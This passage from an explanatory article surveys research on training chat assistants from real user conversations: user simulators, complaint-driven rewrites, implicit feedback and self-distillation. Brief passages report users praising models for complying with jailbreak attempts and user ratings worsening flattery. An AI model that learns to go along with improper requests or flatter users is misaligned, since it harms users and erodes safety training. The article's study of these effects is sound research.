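| None | 51.1% | 61.1 |
| Assistant told to play a user | 53.6% | 73.0 |
| The same, with real opening messages | 56.6% | 74.7 |
| The same, with varied personalities as well | 57.7% | 76.8 |
| Model trained on human turns | 61.5% | 82.8 |

The gains carried over to the second simulator. An assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator scored 88.5 when it talked to that simulator again, almost the same as the 88.7 of the assistant trained with the imitation model. With the second simulator, it scored 10 points lower than the other assistant, apparently because it had learned to suit one predictable simulator. But the second simulator isn't a fully independent check, because it was trained by the same method on later WildChat conversations.

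The strongest evidence comes from 283 people who used the assistants for writing tasks such as blog posts and personal statements. For at least five turns, they compared replies from two assistants side by side and chose the better one. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitation model to the original 58.1 per cent of the time, and to the assistant trained with the simplest role-playing simulator 57.3 per cent of the time. They preferred the assistant trained with the role-playing simulator to the original 50.6 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. So training with a simulator made the assistant somewhat better for users, provided that the simulator had learned from real people.

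A larger simulator improved the assistant only if the simulator had been trained on human turns. When Suh and colleagues increased such a simulator from 7 to 32 billion parameters, the share of WildBench items that the assistant satisfied rose from 60.7 to 64.8 per cent. Larger role-playing simulators brought no significant gain.

The improvement was mostly in creative writing, role-play and editing. In mathematics and coding, the choice of simulator made no significant difference, probably because success there depends more on solving the problem than on interacting with the user. The experiments tested only small assistants, and only in English, so it isn't clear how much a leading model would gain.

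Simulators also become less reliable as the assistant improves. Suh and colleagues' simulator learned how people respond to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so as the assistant changes, the simulator encounters conversations unlike the ones it learned from. They suggest a remedy like DAgger's, which is to deploy the improved assistant occasionally, collect new conversations and retrain the simulator. That would bring back some of the data collection from real users that simulation avoids.

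More recent projects use imitation only as a first stage. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a simulator that learns to predict human messages, then learns from 2,155 conversations in which users explained why they had written each message and how they had understood the assistant's reply. After further training with rewards, it serves as a practice partner for agents. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), UserLM-2.0, the successor to UserLM-8b, also starts from a model trained by imitation.

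### What a simulator inherits

A simulator copies the people in its data. According to Ai2, WildChat mainly attracted developers and others connected with the IT sector. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, found a distinct cluster of conversations about writing prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. An assistant that practises with a simulator trained on this data will get much more practice with programmers than with, say, pensioners. Naous and colleagues note that non-native English speakers often phrase requests differently, and suggest training separate simulators for particular groups.

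The simulator can also learn to be abusive. Automatic filters flagged about a tenth of WildChat's human turns as toxic, and Ai2 suggests that anonymity may have encouraged conversations that people would avoid on a site that required registration. Starting from a base model adds to the risk because base models have usually had no safety training. Suh and colleagues used versions of WildChat without the toxic conversations, whose removal cut the later release by almost a third. This makes the simulator safer but also more polite than the public, so an assistant trained with it gets less training in handling abuse.

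Imitating users also poses a privacy risk. *Trust No Bot* (2024) found that WildChat users revealed identifiable details about themselves and other people. A model trained to reproduce their messages might repeat some of those details.

The old assistant's mistakes can also distort the simulator. *Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) examines simulators that learn from labels describing a whole conversation, such as "frustrated user". If the old assistant's bad answers caused the frustration, the simulator learns to act frustrated whenever it gets that label. It may then complain to a new assistant that has done nothing wrong.

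They illustrate the effect with a shopping assistant that can recommend one of two items. Users buy one item 80 per cent of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20 per cent. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of its conversations ended in a purchase. If a new assistant always recommended the more popular item, real users would buy 80 per cent of the time. But a simulator controlled by labels for the outcome would still buy only 50 per cent of the time, so the developer would see no improvement.

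UserLM-8b's goals also came from summaries of whole conversations. But a goal such as converting a website depends much less on the assistant's answers than frustration does, so the bias is probably smaller. Tennenholtz and colleagues recommend using traits that exist before the conversation starts, such as low patience, so that frustration appears only if the assistant causes it.

### How seldom users say what they think

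Suh and colleagues needed separate judges because their simulator produced only messages, and users rarely say in their messages whether the last answer was any good. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, Naous, Boutilier and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to classify 238,636 follow-up messages from WildChat and measure how often they contained such feedback.

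| Reaction | Follow-up messages | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criticism, such as a correction or complaint | 33,776 | 14.15% |
| Praise or thanks | 3,001 | 1.26% |
| Neither | the rest | 84.59% |

Criticism was 11 times as common as praise, but only about 15 per cent of conversations contained either. A system that learned only from explicit reactions would therefore learn nothing from most conversations, and almost all of its feedback would be about its failures.

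The "neither" group includes new topics and further questions, some of which come from dissatisfied users. "Can you do that for me?" would probably fall into this group, although it suggests that the user didn't want a list of steps. The figures exclude people who left without replying. The researchers had also removed toxic conversations, which may have contained some of the angriest criticism.

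The rates also vary with the kind of work. Naous, Boutilier and colleagues cite a study of coding agents in which users pushed back against the output 44 per cent of the time. That study counted interruptions as well as corrections, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but people may well object more often when they can see that a program doesn't work.

Since most users don't state their opinion, the researchers had Gemini infer it. For each follow-up message, Gemini wrote what the user might have been thinking and a rating from 1 to 5. The researchers then trained simulators to produce these thoughts and ratings before each message. An assistant could then learn from the simulated user's ratings, without a separate judge.

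Using the simulator's ratings worked about as well as using a judge's and took less than half the computation. A small assistant satisfied 28.8 per cent of WildBench items before training, 41.4 per cent after training with the simulator's ratings, and 41.1 per cent after training with a judge's. But an assistant trained with a role-playing simulator and a judge reached 39.8 per cent, so learning from real users mattered much less here than in Suh and colleagues' experiments.

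The inferred ratings are also only a rough guide to what people think. On 909 conversations that real users had rated, the simulators' ratings correlated at about 0.4 with the users' own, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. For role-playing models of the same sizes, the correlation was between 0.24 and 0.34.

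## Corrections and complaints in assistant chat logs

Users' messages can also improve an assistant without a simulator, if the developer treats them as comments on its answers. About a seventh of the follow-up messages in WildChat contain criticism, and unlike a thumbs-down, criticism often explains what was wrong. The developer can use the explanation to produce a better answer, then train the assistant to prefer that answer to the original.

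### From a complaint to a training example

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a WildChat conversation in which a user asked for "a 2000 word essay" on political ideologies. ChatGPT's essay had about 9,500 characters, or roughly 1,500 words, and the user replied "i said 2000 + word". A developer can turn this exchange into training data in five steps.

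1. A language model reads the follow-up message and decides whether it is a complaint, praise or a new request.
2. A model works out what was wrong, which in this case is the length. Some methods have it write this down, while others leave it to the model that revises the answer.
3. A model reads the essay and the complaint and writes a longer essay.
4. A reward model scores both essays, and the developer discards the pair if the new essay scores lower.
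5. The developer attaches both essays to the original request, without the complaint, and trains the assistant to prefer the longer one.

Because the complaint is missing from the final training example, the assistant learns to write an essay of the right length the first time.

Each of the first four steps uses a model's judgement in place of a human label. The model replaces the user's thumbs-down in the first step, a crowdworker who explains the fault and writes a better reply in the next two, and a person who ranks the two answers in the fourth. The user supplies the complaint, but only models interpret it and assess whether the new essay addresses it.

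The last step usually relies on direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, it increases

log σ( β · [ log (π(new) / π₀(new)) − log (π(old) / π₀(old)) ] )

π is the probability that the assistant gives to an answer, and π₀ is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives to it. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the pair counts. At first the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0 and σ gives 0.5. If training makes the new essay 150 times as probable and the old one 1/150 as probable, the bracket is about 10, and with β at 0.1, σ gives 0.73. A 150-fold change in the essay's probability requires only a small change for each token, because the essay has more than 2,000 tokens.

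### Rewrites and user histories

Jin and colleagues call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). They used GPT-4o to sort the messages in WildChat, and it classed 26.5 per cent of all user messages, or 36 per cent of follow-up messages, as further attempts at the same task with some feedback. The share of follow-ups is well above the one-seventh that contained criticism in the count given earlier, mostly because GPT-4o used a broader definition. It also counted requests such as "give me 20 more make them creative", which asks for more ideas without necessarily criticising the first 20.

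Jin and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. To avoid training it on ChatGPT's writing, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama write new answers, then revise them in response to the users' complaints. Some of this feedback was probably misleading because the complaints were about ChatGPT's answers. For example, a user's complaint that an essay was too short might have been applied to an essay by Llama that was long enough.

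The method also has a model read each user's past messages and list up to five points about how that person likes to be answered, for instance with statistics. The researchers call this list a persona and add it to the context during training. Personas matter because users' preferences differ. Of 5,000 users, 50 per cent seemed to prefer full answers and 36 per cent short ones.

A second version of RLHI does not need complaints, so it can use the many requests that users didn't follow up. For each request, Llama generates 64 answers, and a reward model given the persona picks the best and the worst as a training pair.

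Each version had a baseline that left out its main input. In one baseline, Llama wrote new answers without seeing the old answer or the complaint. In the other, the reward model didn't see the persona. To test the results, the researchers took the last five conversations from each of 100 users and had OpenAI's o3 model compare each new answer with ChatGPT's original. The table shows how often o3 preferred the new answer.

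| Training | Suits the user | Follows instructions | Overall | Overall, with persona supplied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 38.2% | 30.6% | 32.5% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites without the complaint | 52.5% | 41.3% | 46.3% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites with the complaint | 54.6% | 45.5% | 52.0% | 54.9% |
| Rewards without the persona | 52.7% | 43.3% | 47.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewards with the persona | 61.0% | 46.8% | 51.3% | 52.5% |

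Rewriting the answers without seeing the complaints raised the overall score by 13.8 points, and letting the model read the complaints added another 5.7. The complaints made almost no difference on two standard tests that don't involve particular users, raising the score from 34.7 to 35.2 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 50.0 to 51.2 on Arena-Hard. So the model seems to have learned more from the complaints about what these users wanted than about how to answer well in general.

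Most of the improvement depended on the reward model's quality checks. When Jin and colleagues skipped them, the complaint-guided rewrites raised the user-based score by 2.5 points, compared with 23.4 with the checks. Reward models usually learn from people's rankings of answers, so the method still depends on human labels, even though nobody labelled these conversations.

The user-based test is also somewhat biased towards the method, because o3 judged the answers using a persona generated with the same instructions as the assistant's persona. But ten people who compared answers without knowing which model wrote them also preferred the two RLHI models to the original Llama, in 72.6 and 74.0 per cent of cases.

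The researchers also tried the rewrites on reasoning. They had no real conversations to use, so they took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and simulated a user who pointed to the first wrong step without correcting it. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The simulated feedback relied on people having already marked every step as right or wrong, but a real user who asks for help with a problem often can't spot the faulty step.

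### Learning from plentiful complaints and scarce praise

*DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) does not use a reward model. It uses WildFeedback, a set of 88,920 WildChat conversations that GPT-4 checked for signs of satisfaction and dissatisfaction. GPT-4 had drawn its criteria from conversations with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It found dissatisfaction in about 12 per cent of the conversations and satisfaction in about 5 per cent.

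An older method, SPIN, trains a model to prefer good existing answers to its own. With chat logs, that limits it to the few answers that users praised. DRIFT instead uses the answer that drew a complaint as the worse one and a new answer from the model being trained as the better one. After each round of training, the improved model writes new answers for the next round. In the essay example, DRIFT would train the model to prefer its own new essay to ChatGPT's short one, without checking whether the new essay had 2,000 words.

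Wang, Li and colleagues trained two versions of the open model Qwen2.5 and compared DRIFT with SPIN and iterative DPO. In iterative DPO, the model generates both answers but is given the complaint only for the preferred one. The table gives WildBench scores after two rounds of training with about 4,000 examples.

| Training | 7 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.7 | 55.1 |
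| SPIN | 37.9 | 44.0 |
| Iterative DPO | 48.9 | 56.6 |
| DRIFT | 51.1 | 57.6 |

With all of the roughly 11,000 complaints, DRIFT reached 51.7 and 58.3. The smaller model kept improving with DRIFT until the fourth round, while the other two methods peaked in the first.

The researchers explain SPIN's failure mathematically. DPO pushes the model towards the preferred answer and away from the other one. Once the model writes like the praised answers, both answers in a pair look alike, so the two pushes largely cancel out. DRIFT uses a real failure as the rejected answer in every pair, so the answers stay different. The proof that this improves the model relies on the new answer being better than the old one often enough, which DRIFT doesn't check.

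This explains why SPIN might stop helping, but not why it made the models so much worse. A simpler explanation is that the praised answers came from old versions of ChatGPT. On the same WildBench scale, one version of GPT-3.5 scored 30.0, far below Qwen2.5 before any training. Users in 2023 may have been grateful for answers that would make a newer model worse if it copied them.

The age of the disliked answers may also explain some of DRIFT's success. If the new model usually writes better than the old ChatGPT, then preferring its answers would help whether or not anyone had complained. Two of the paper's results support this explanation. DRIFT worked about as well on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 scored the answers and no user complained. It also worked almost as well when the model couldn't read the complaint while writing its new answer (51.0 against 51.7 for the smaller model).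 Replacing the disliked answers with randomly chosen ChatGPT answers would show how much the dissatisfaction itself contributes.

Some of the gain may also come from longer answers, which automatic judges tend to favour. The smaller model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 37.7 to 46.6 per cent, but the gain was only 3 points after correcting for length.

### When the content of a complaint doesn't help

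Liu and colleagues tested more directly whether it helps to use what users say in their complaints. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations from a website where people compare chatbots.

The researchers first studied when and why people complain. Two findings suggest that complaints are reasonable evidence of a bad answer. Complaints become more common as a conversation goes on, probably in part because satisfied people leave. They also rarely follow a refusal to help. The models refused in fewer than 3 per cent of cases, and no more often before complaints than at other times. But an unclear request can also lead to a complaint. In LMSYS, requests that led to complaints had an average quality score of 0.23, compared with 0.31 for requests in general. There was no such difference in WildChat.

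Praise was more worrying, because the messages that led to it were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read some of them, they found users praising the model for going along with improper requests. Some users were trying to "jailbreak" the model, or get round its safety training, and used praise to encourage it. An assistant trained to repeat praised answers could therefore become less safe.

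Finding the feedback was also difficult. The researchers labelled every follow-up message in about 110 conversations by hand and had GPT-4o mini label them too. The model found only 36 per cent of the messages that contained feedback, and 39 per cent of the messages it flagged contained none. A larger model might do better, but RLHI's rewrites and DRIFT also depend on a similar step to find feedback.

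For the main experiment, GPT-4o mini wrote new answers to 20,000 requests from each source, and the researchers trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate those answers. They varied which requests they used and whether they gave GPT-4o mini the complaint. They tested the trained models on MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions written for the benchmark, and on 500 WildBench questions, which are about five times as long. The table shows the results with WildChat data. The two tests use different scales.

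| Answers used for training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Requests that led to complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Showing GPT-4o mini the complaint gave the best results on the short questions and the worst of the three on the long ones. With LMSYS data, doing so again lowered both WildBench scores but helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

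Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Fixing specific failures may help with easy tasks but not with hard ones, or the training may teach a model to guess at wishes that the user hasn't expressed. Guessing is useful when a request is vague, but WildBench requests tend to be detailed, and a model that adds things nobody asked for follows them less closely. For example, the user who wanted an essay had asked for 2,000 words, so a longer essay is a better answer to her request. But the user who wanted summer camp ideas mentioned creativity only after seeing the first list, so a model trained on the revised list learns to make every list creative, whether or not the user asks for that.

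A reward model's ratings of the WildChat answers fit the second explanation. Given only the original request, the model rated the answer that used the complaint above the one written from scratch in 9 per cent of cases. Given the complaint as well, it did so in 44 per cent. That is still less than half, which may mean that the complaint didn't help or that the model failed to recognise a corrected answer, the weakness that Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe.

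RLHI's better results don't necessarily contradict these. Jin and colleagues discarded poor rewrites and trained the model to prefer better answers over worse ones, instead of only imitating the better ones. They saw a clear benefit from the complaints only when they tested the model on users' own preferences. Liu and colleagues used a much stronger model to write the new answers, which left less room for the complaints to improve them.

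### Silence isn't disapproval or approval

Complaints come only from people who react, and most people don't. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, examine what can be learned from the rest. In their example, a user who copies an answer probably liked it, but one who doesn't copy it may have liked it too. Copying also depends on the kind of answer, since people often copy a useful fact into a document but seldom copy small talk, even when they enjoy it.

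Suppose p is the probability that a user likes an answer and t is the probability that she is in a position to react, so that the probability of a copy is p × t. If she doesn't copy the answer, the probability that she liked it anyway is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

For a factual answer with p at 0.7 and t at 0.8, this is 32 per cent. For small talk of the same quality, with t at 0.1, it is 68 per cent. A developer who counted both as failures would be wrong much more often about the small talk, and the assistant would wrongly learn that factual answers are better than friendly ones.

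The method, ImplicitRM, trains one model to estimate p and another to estimate t. It counts each uncopied answer as partly good and partly bad, in the proportions given by the formula, and updates the estimates as it learns. The researchers tested it on three datasets with known labels by hiding most of the labels, as if few users had reacted. They measured the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained, where 1 is perfect. Treating silence as disapproval gave 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55, the best existing method gave 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75, and ImplicitRM gave 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79.

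Real logs would be harder to learn from. When the researchers tested different reaction rates, at least 10 per cent of satisfied users reacted, whereas users of Meta's assistant gave a heart to about 0.1 per cent of messages. The log also shows only how often people copy an answer, so if they rarely copy a certain kind, they may dislike it or just have no use for a copy. The proof that ImplicitRM is unbiased assumes that ImplicitRM has already told these cases apart.

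The same problem should affect complaints, although Wang, Yang and colleagues didn't study them. A user notices at once when a program won't run, but may never notice a wrong date in a history essay. An assistant that learned only from complaints would get plenty of correction on obvious mistakes and little on those that are hard to spot.

### Different feedback, different updates

The problem Liu and colleagues found with unspoken wishes suggests that an assistant should learn only some corrections as general rules. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to separate these from the rest. A model splits each follow-up message into single points and compares each point with the original request.

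- A "Fix" is something that every fully correct answer to the request must have, such as the 2,000 words in the essay.
- A "Spec" is an optional refinement, such as explaining an idea with a comparison to a kitchen.
- A "Null" gives no usable guidance about the original task, for example because it asks for an unrelated poem.

The researchers' system, SLIFT, trains two small add-ons to the same model. The first learns from the Fixes, so that the assistant meets such requirements by default. The second learns from the Specs. It reads the request and the first add-on's answer, then either leaves the answer alone or suggests a refinement, which the first add-on adds to its answer. SLIFT does not train on the Nulls. The model sorts the feedback itself, without a stronger model or a reward model.

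Qwen3, a model with 8 billion parameters, classed only 19 per cent of the points from real conversations as Fixes, which the assistant could learn as general rules. It classed 43 per cent as Specs and 38 per cent as Nulls. If these shares are roughly right, a method that treats all feedback alike mostly teaches the assistant optional preferences and noise.

The gains from real conversations were modest. Ministral, a model with 14 billion parameters, improved from 65.9 to 69.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. Its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 63.8 to 66.4 per cent, and its score on a test of knowledge and reasoning barely changed. When Li, Pan and colleagues used both Fixes and Specs to train the first add-on, the IFEval score rose only to 67.6 per cent, so keeping the two apart accounted for about half of the IFEval gain.

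Another variant more strongly supports the idea that unrequested refinements do harm. The researchers trained the second add-on only on cases where a refinement was needed, so it never learned to leave an answer alone. The IFEval score fell to 57.6 per cent, well below its level before any training.

SLIFT did better with simulated users, whose feedback is much easier to learn from. Another model judged that 97 per cent of the tasks with simulated users contained relevant, specific and actionable feedback, compared with 50 per cent of the tasks with real users. Comparing the same kinds of task barely narrowed the gap. Results from experiments with simulated complaints, including RLHI's reasoning test, may therefore overstate how much chatbots can learn from real chat logs.

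### What companies do with users' chats

According to ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026), the makers of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say that they store users' chats and use them for training, though users can delete past chats or change their settings. Turning off the relevant ChatGPT setting keeps new chats out of training but doesn't withdraw earlier ones, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) explains.

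*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) uses leaked documents to describe an OpenAI programme in which people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve the company's models. *Project Lily* (Cornelißen, 2026) adds that hundreds of outside contractors rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers, sometimes after reading whole conversations. One aim is to make the model flatter users less. Users' own ratings had probably made the flattery worse in 2025. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human reviewers to improve its models. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) reports that Meta has used contract workers for the same purpose. Commercial training on chat logs therefore still involves some human labelling, even if users label nothing.

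Using human reviewers creates a privacy problem that a purely automatic method would partly avoid. OpenAI hides usernames and tries to remove personal details, but it admits that some sensitive information can get through. Meta's contractors reported seeing users' real names. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) cites a 2025 court ruling that, in the European Union, the company that collects people's data must inform them.

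Companies mostly keep secret how they turn the chats into training data. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford University, told ABC News that outsiders don't really know what companies remove from the data or how they clean it. It is also unclear whether any company trains its chatbots on complaints as the researchers did in these experiments.

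## Self-distillation: learning from how the user's reply changes the model's answer

Most of the methods in the previous section need extra steps to turn a complaint into training data, such as recognising it, rewriting the answer and checking the new version. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues skip all of these steps. The model calculates how likely each word of its original answer is, first without the user's follow-up message and then with it. Training then discourages the words that the follow-up made less likely and reinforces those it made more likely.

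Distillation normally means training a small model, the student, to match the probabilities of a larger one, the teacher. In self-distillation, the same model fills both roles. It is the teacher when its context includes the user's follow-up message, and the student when it doesn't. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) had developed the technique for tasks such as programming, where the feedback can be an error message. Their model solved 48.8 per cent of a set of contest problems, compared with 41.2 per cent for a model that learned only from whether its programs passed the tests.

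### Scoring an answer twice

For the second reading, the system adds the follow-up message to the user's request and tells the model to use it to guide the answer. The model doesn't write a new answer. It only calculates how likely each word of the old one would now be. The score for each word is

log p(word | context, follow-up) − log p(word | context)

The context includes the conversation so far and the earlier words of the answer. In practice the calculation uses tokens, so punctuation marks get scores too.

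In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a YES or NO answer. The model answers "YES, water is wet." and the user replies "I said YES or NO only." This table uses invented probabilities to show the arithmetic.

| Token | Probability without the follow-up | Probability with it | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| YES | 0.60 | 0.62 | +0.03 |
| , | 0.50 | 0.02 | −3.22 |
| water | 0.70 | 0.35 | −0.69 |
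| is | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| wet | 0.90 | 0.88 | −0.02 |
| . | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.05 |

For the comma, the calculation is log 0.02 − log 0.50 = −3.91 + 0.69 = −3.22. This token gets most of the penalty because the answer should have ended after "YES". The probabilities of "is" and "wet" hardly change, since both words are obvious continuations once the model has written "YES, water". A thumbs-down would have counted against the whole answer, including the correct "YES".

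These scores cover only the words in the answer. The full distillation loss compares the probabilities of every possible next word at each position:

Σ over positions Σ over words p(word | context) · log [ p(word | context) / p(word | context, follow-up) ]

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Suppose that after "YES" the complaint raises the probability of stopping from 0.45 to 0.97, and lowers that of all continuations other than the comma from 0.05 to 0.01. Treating those continuations as one, this position adds

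0.50 · log(0.50/0.02) + 0.45 · log(0.45/0.97) + 0.05 · log(0.05/0.01) = 1.34

Training reduces the loss by moving the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. This makes the model more likely to stop after "YES" in its first reply. The teacher's probabilities stay fixed during each update. Otherwise, training could also reduce the loss by teaching the model to ignore the follow-up message.

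Kleine Buening and colleagues used the simpler word scores in their experiments. These scores give the same update on average as the full loss if the model being trained wrote the answer. But ChatGPT wrote the answers in the real conversations they used for training, so, as they acknowledge, the training only approximates the intended method.

The method doesn't separate feedback from other follow-up messages. It relies on irrelevant messages changing the probabilities very little. In one of the paper's examples, a user who has received a draft email asks for 27 times 4, and the scores stay close to zero. When a user asks for a more formal version instead, words such as "Hey" and "Just" get strongly negative scores. Changes of subject sometimes produced slightly positive scores, so the method can treat them as mild approval.

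The email also shows that the method doesn't distinguish mistakes from preferences the user hadn't mentioned. A model trained for all users may therefore have the problem Liu and colleagues suspected, and become more formal with people who never wanted that.

### Results on real conversations

The researchers started with about 20,000 conversations from WildFeedback, the filtered WildChat data that DRIFT also used. About 6,000 had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 gave about 50,000 examples, each made up of a context, an answer and the user's next message.

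They trained two sizes of the open model Qwen3 and two versions of Olmo3, one of which had already learned from preferences. The table gives scores before and after training. "Hard prompts" are the mathematics and coding questions in Arena-Hard, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
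| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain imitation of the logged answers | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 58.1 → 51.2 |
| Olmo3-7B | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B, with preference training | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

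Qwen3-8B improved slightly on every test. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on hard prompts. The researchers chose the learning rate by trying four values on Qwen3-4B, which may have helped it gain more than the other models. Most of the changes in Olmo3's scores are too small to distinguish from chance, because the paper gives no margins of error for these scores.

The unfiltered conversations were a random sample of WildChat, the same size as the filtered set. Training on them produced about half the gain on AlpacaEval and IFEval, and lowered the score on hard prompts by 0.6 points. So the method can work on ordinary chat logs, but it works better on conversations selected because they contain feedback.

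Training Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged ChatGPT answers halved its AlpacaEval score. As with SPIN, much of the drop is probably due to the age of the answers, and users had expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations. Because imitation lowered the score, the gains from self-distillation can't come from copying ChatGPT, but they might partly come from having any extra text in the model's context. Pairing each answer with a message from an unrelated conversation would show how much the users' own words contributed.

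### When the follow-up message helps

The teacher has to infer from the user's message what was wrong, and stronger models are better at this. In programming experiments by Hübotter and colleagues, self-distillation's advantage over pass-or-fail rewards grew with model size, and at 1.5 billion parameters self-distillation did worse than those rewards. This may be why the smaller Qwen3 lost ground on hard prompts.

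Another possible reason is that self-distillation can make a model overconfident. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. With the solution in view, the teacher wrote words like "wait" and "maybe" less often. The student learned to drop them too, although it still needed to check its work. One model's score on a competition test fell by about 40 per cent. The damage was smaller when the teacher saw less of the solution, and users' messages seldom contain a full solution.

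The method also has trouble teaching a model something it never does. Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, had models try each mathematics problem 128 times before training. Self-distillation on the model's own answers worked well for problems the model already solved more than 60 per cent of the time. It barely helped with problems where all 128 attempts had failed, even though the teacher could solve some of them. Training on answers the teacher wrote worked much better for those problems.

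This is because the method only adjusts probabilities along the answer the student gave. Stopping after "YES" is easy to learn because the model already does it fairly often. If a user points out that a proof needs a completely different approach, the teacher can make the first wrong step less likely, but the later steps of the right proof don't appear in the student's answer. The model can learn them only after it starts to write the earlier ones.

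The content of the feedback also matters. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 282 mathematics problems and compared three kinds of feedback.

| Feedback on each attempt | Average accuracy over 12 tries |
| --- | --- |
| Whether the final answer was right | 19.7% |
| A correct solution to the problem | 30.6% |
| A step-by-step correction of the attempt | 35.8% |

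The first row used ordinary training on rewards, and the other two used self-distillation. The correct solution gave the teacher everything it needed, but its wording differed from the student's, so nearly every word of the student's attempt became less likely, even when the attempt was entirely right. The step-by-step correction repeated the student's correct steps word for word and replaced only the first wrong one. Correct steps then became more likely, and the low scores clustered around the mistake.

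Small changes to the wording of the correction had large effects. When the correction marked a step as correct without repeating it, the words of that step became less likely. When the correction quoted the wrong step before fixing it, the wrong words became more likely, probably because language models tend to continue a passage the same way it continued earlier in the context.

These findings suggest that "I said YES or NO only" is useful feedback because it names one requirement and leaves the rest of the answer alone. "That's wrong" should be much less useful, because it comes before the answer in the teacher's input, where nothing shows what it refers to. Quoting a false sentence to object to it might even reinforce it. But nobody has tested this on chat logs. Kara and Ersoy's feedback came from a larger model that had the correct solution, and they tested on only 30 problems, which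 they also used to pick the best stage of training for each measure.

Many follow-up messages contain no correction. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a judge model to turn each reply into a score and, where possible, a hint for the teacher. With simulated users, the model took about 30 sessions to adapt to what they wanted when it learned only from the hints, through self-distillation, and about 10 when it also learned from the scores.

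### Adapting to one person

A preference such as formality does less harm if the model learns it only for the person who expressed it. Kleine Buening and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a model could adapt to one user through conversation, without ratings or a description of what the user liked.

In the first test, Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who wanted them concise, casual and suitable for beginners. Qwen3-8B played the user, commenting on each summary, and also judged the results. The judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's more than 85 per cent of the time after 50 interactions, and more than 95 per cent of the time after 200. Training worked at least as well as describing the preferences in the original model's prompt. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

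In the second test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 interactions for each. Claude Haiku 4.5 played the user and the judge, because smaller models had proved unreliable in both roles. Qwen3-8B kept the earlier preferences as it learned new ones.

Real users would be much harder to learn from. The researchers told the simulated users to comment only on how well an answer matched their preferences, so almost every message was relevant feedback. At the rate of criticism and praise in WildChat, collecting 50 pieces of feedback would take more than 300 follow-up messages, and many of the comments would be about mistakes rather than style. The researchers also told the judge to ignore whether the answers were correct, so the win rates don't show that the summaries remained accurate.

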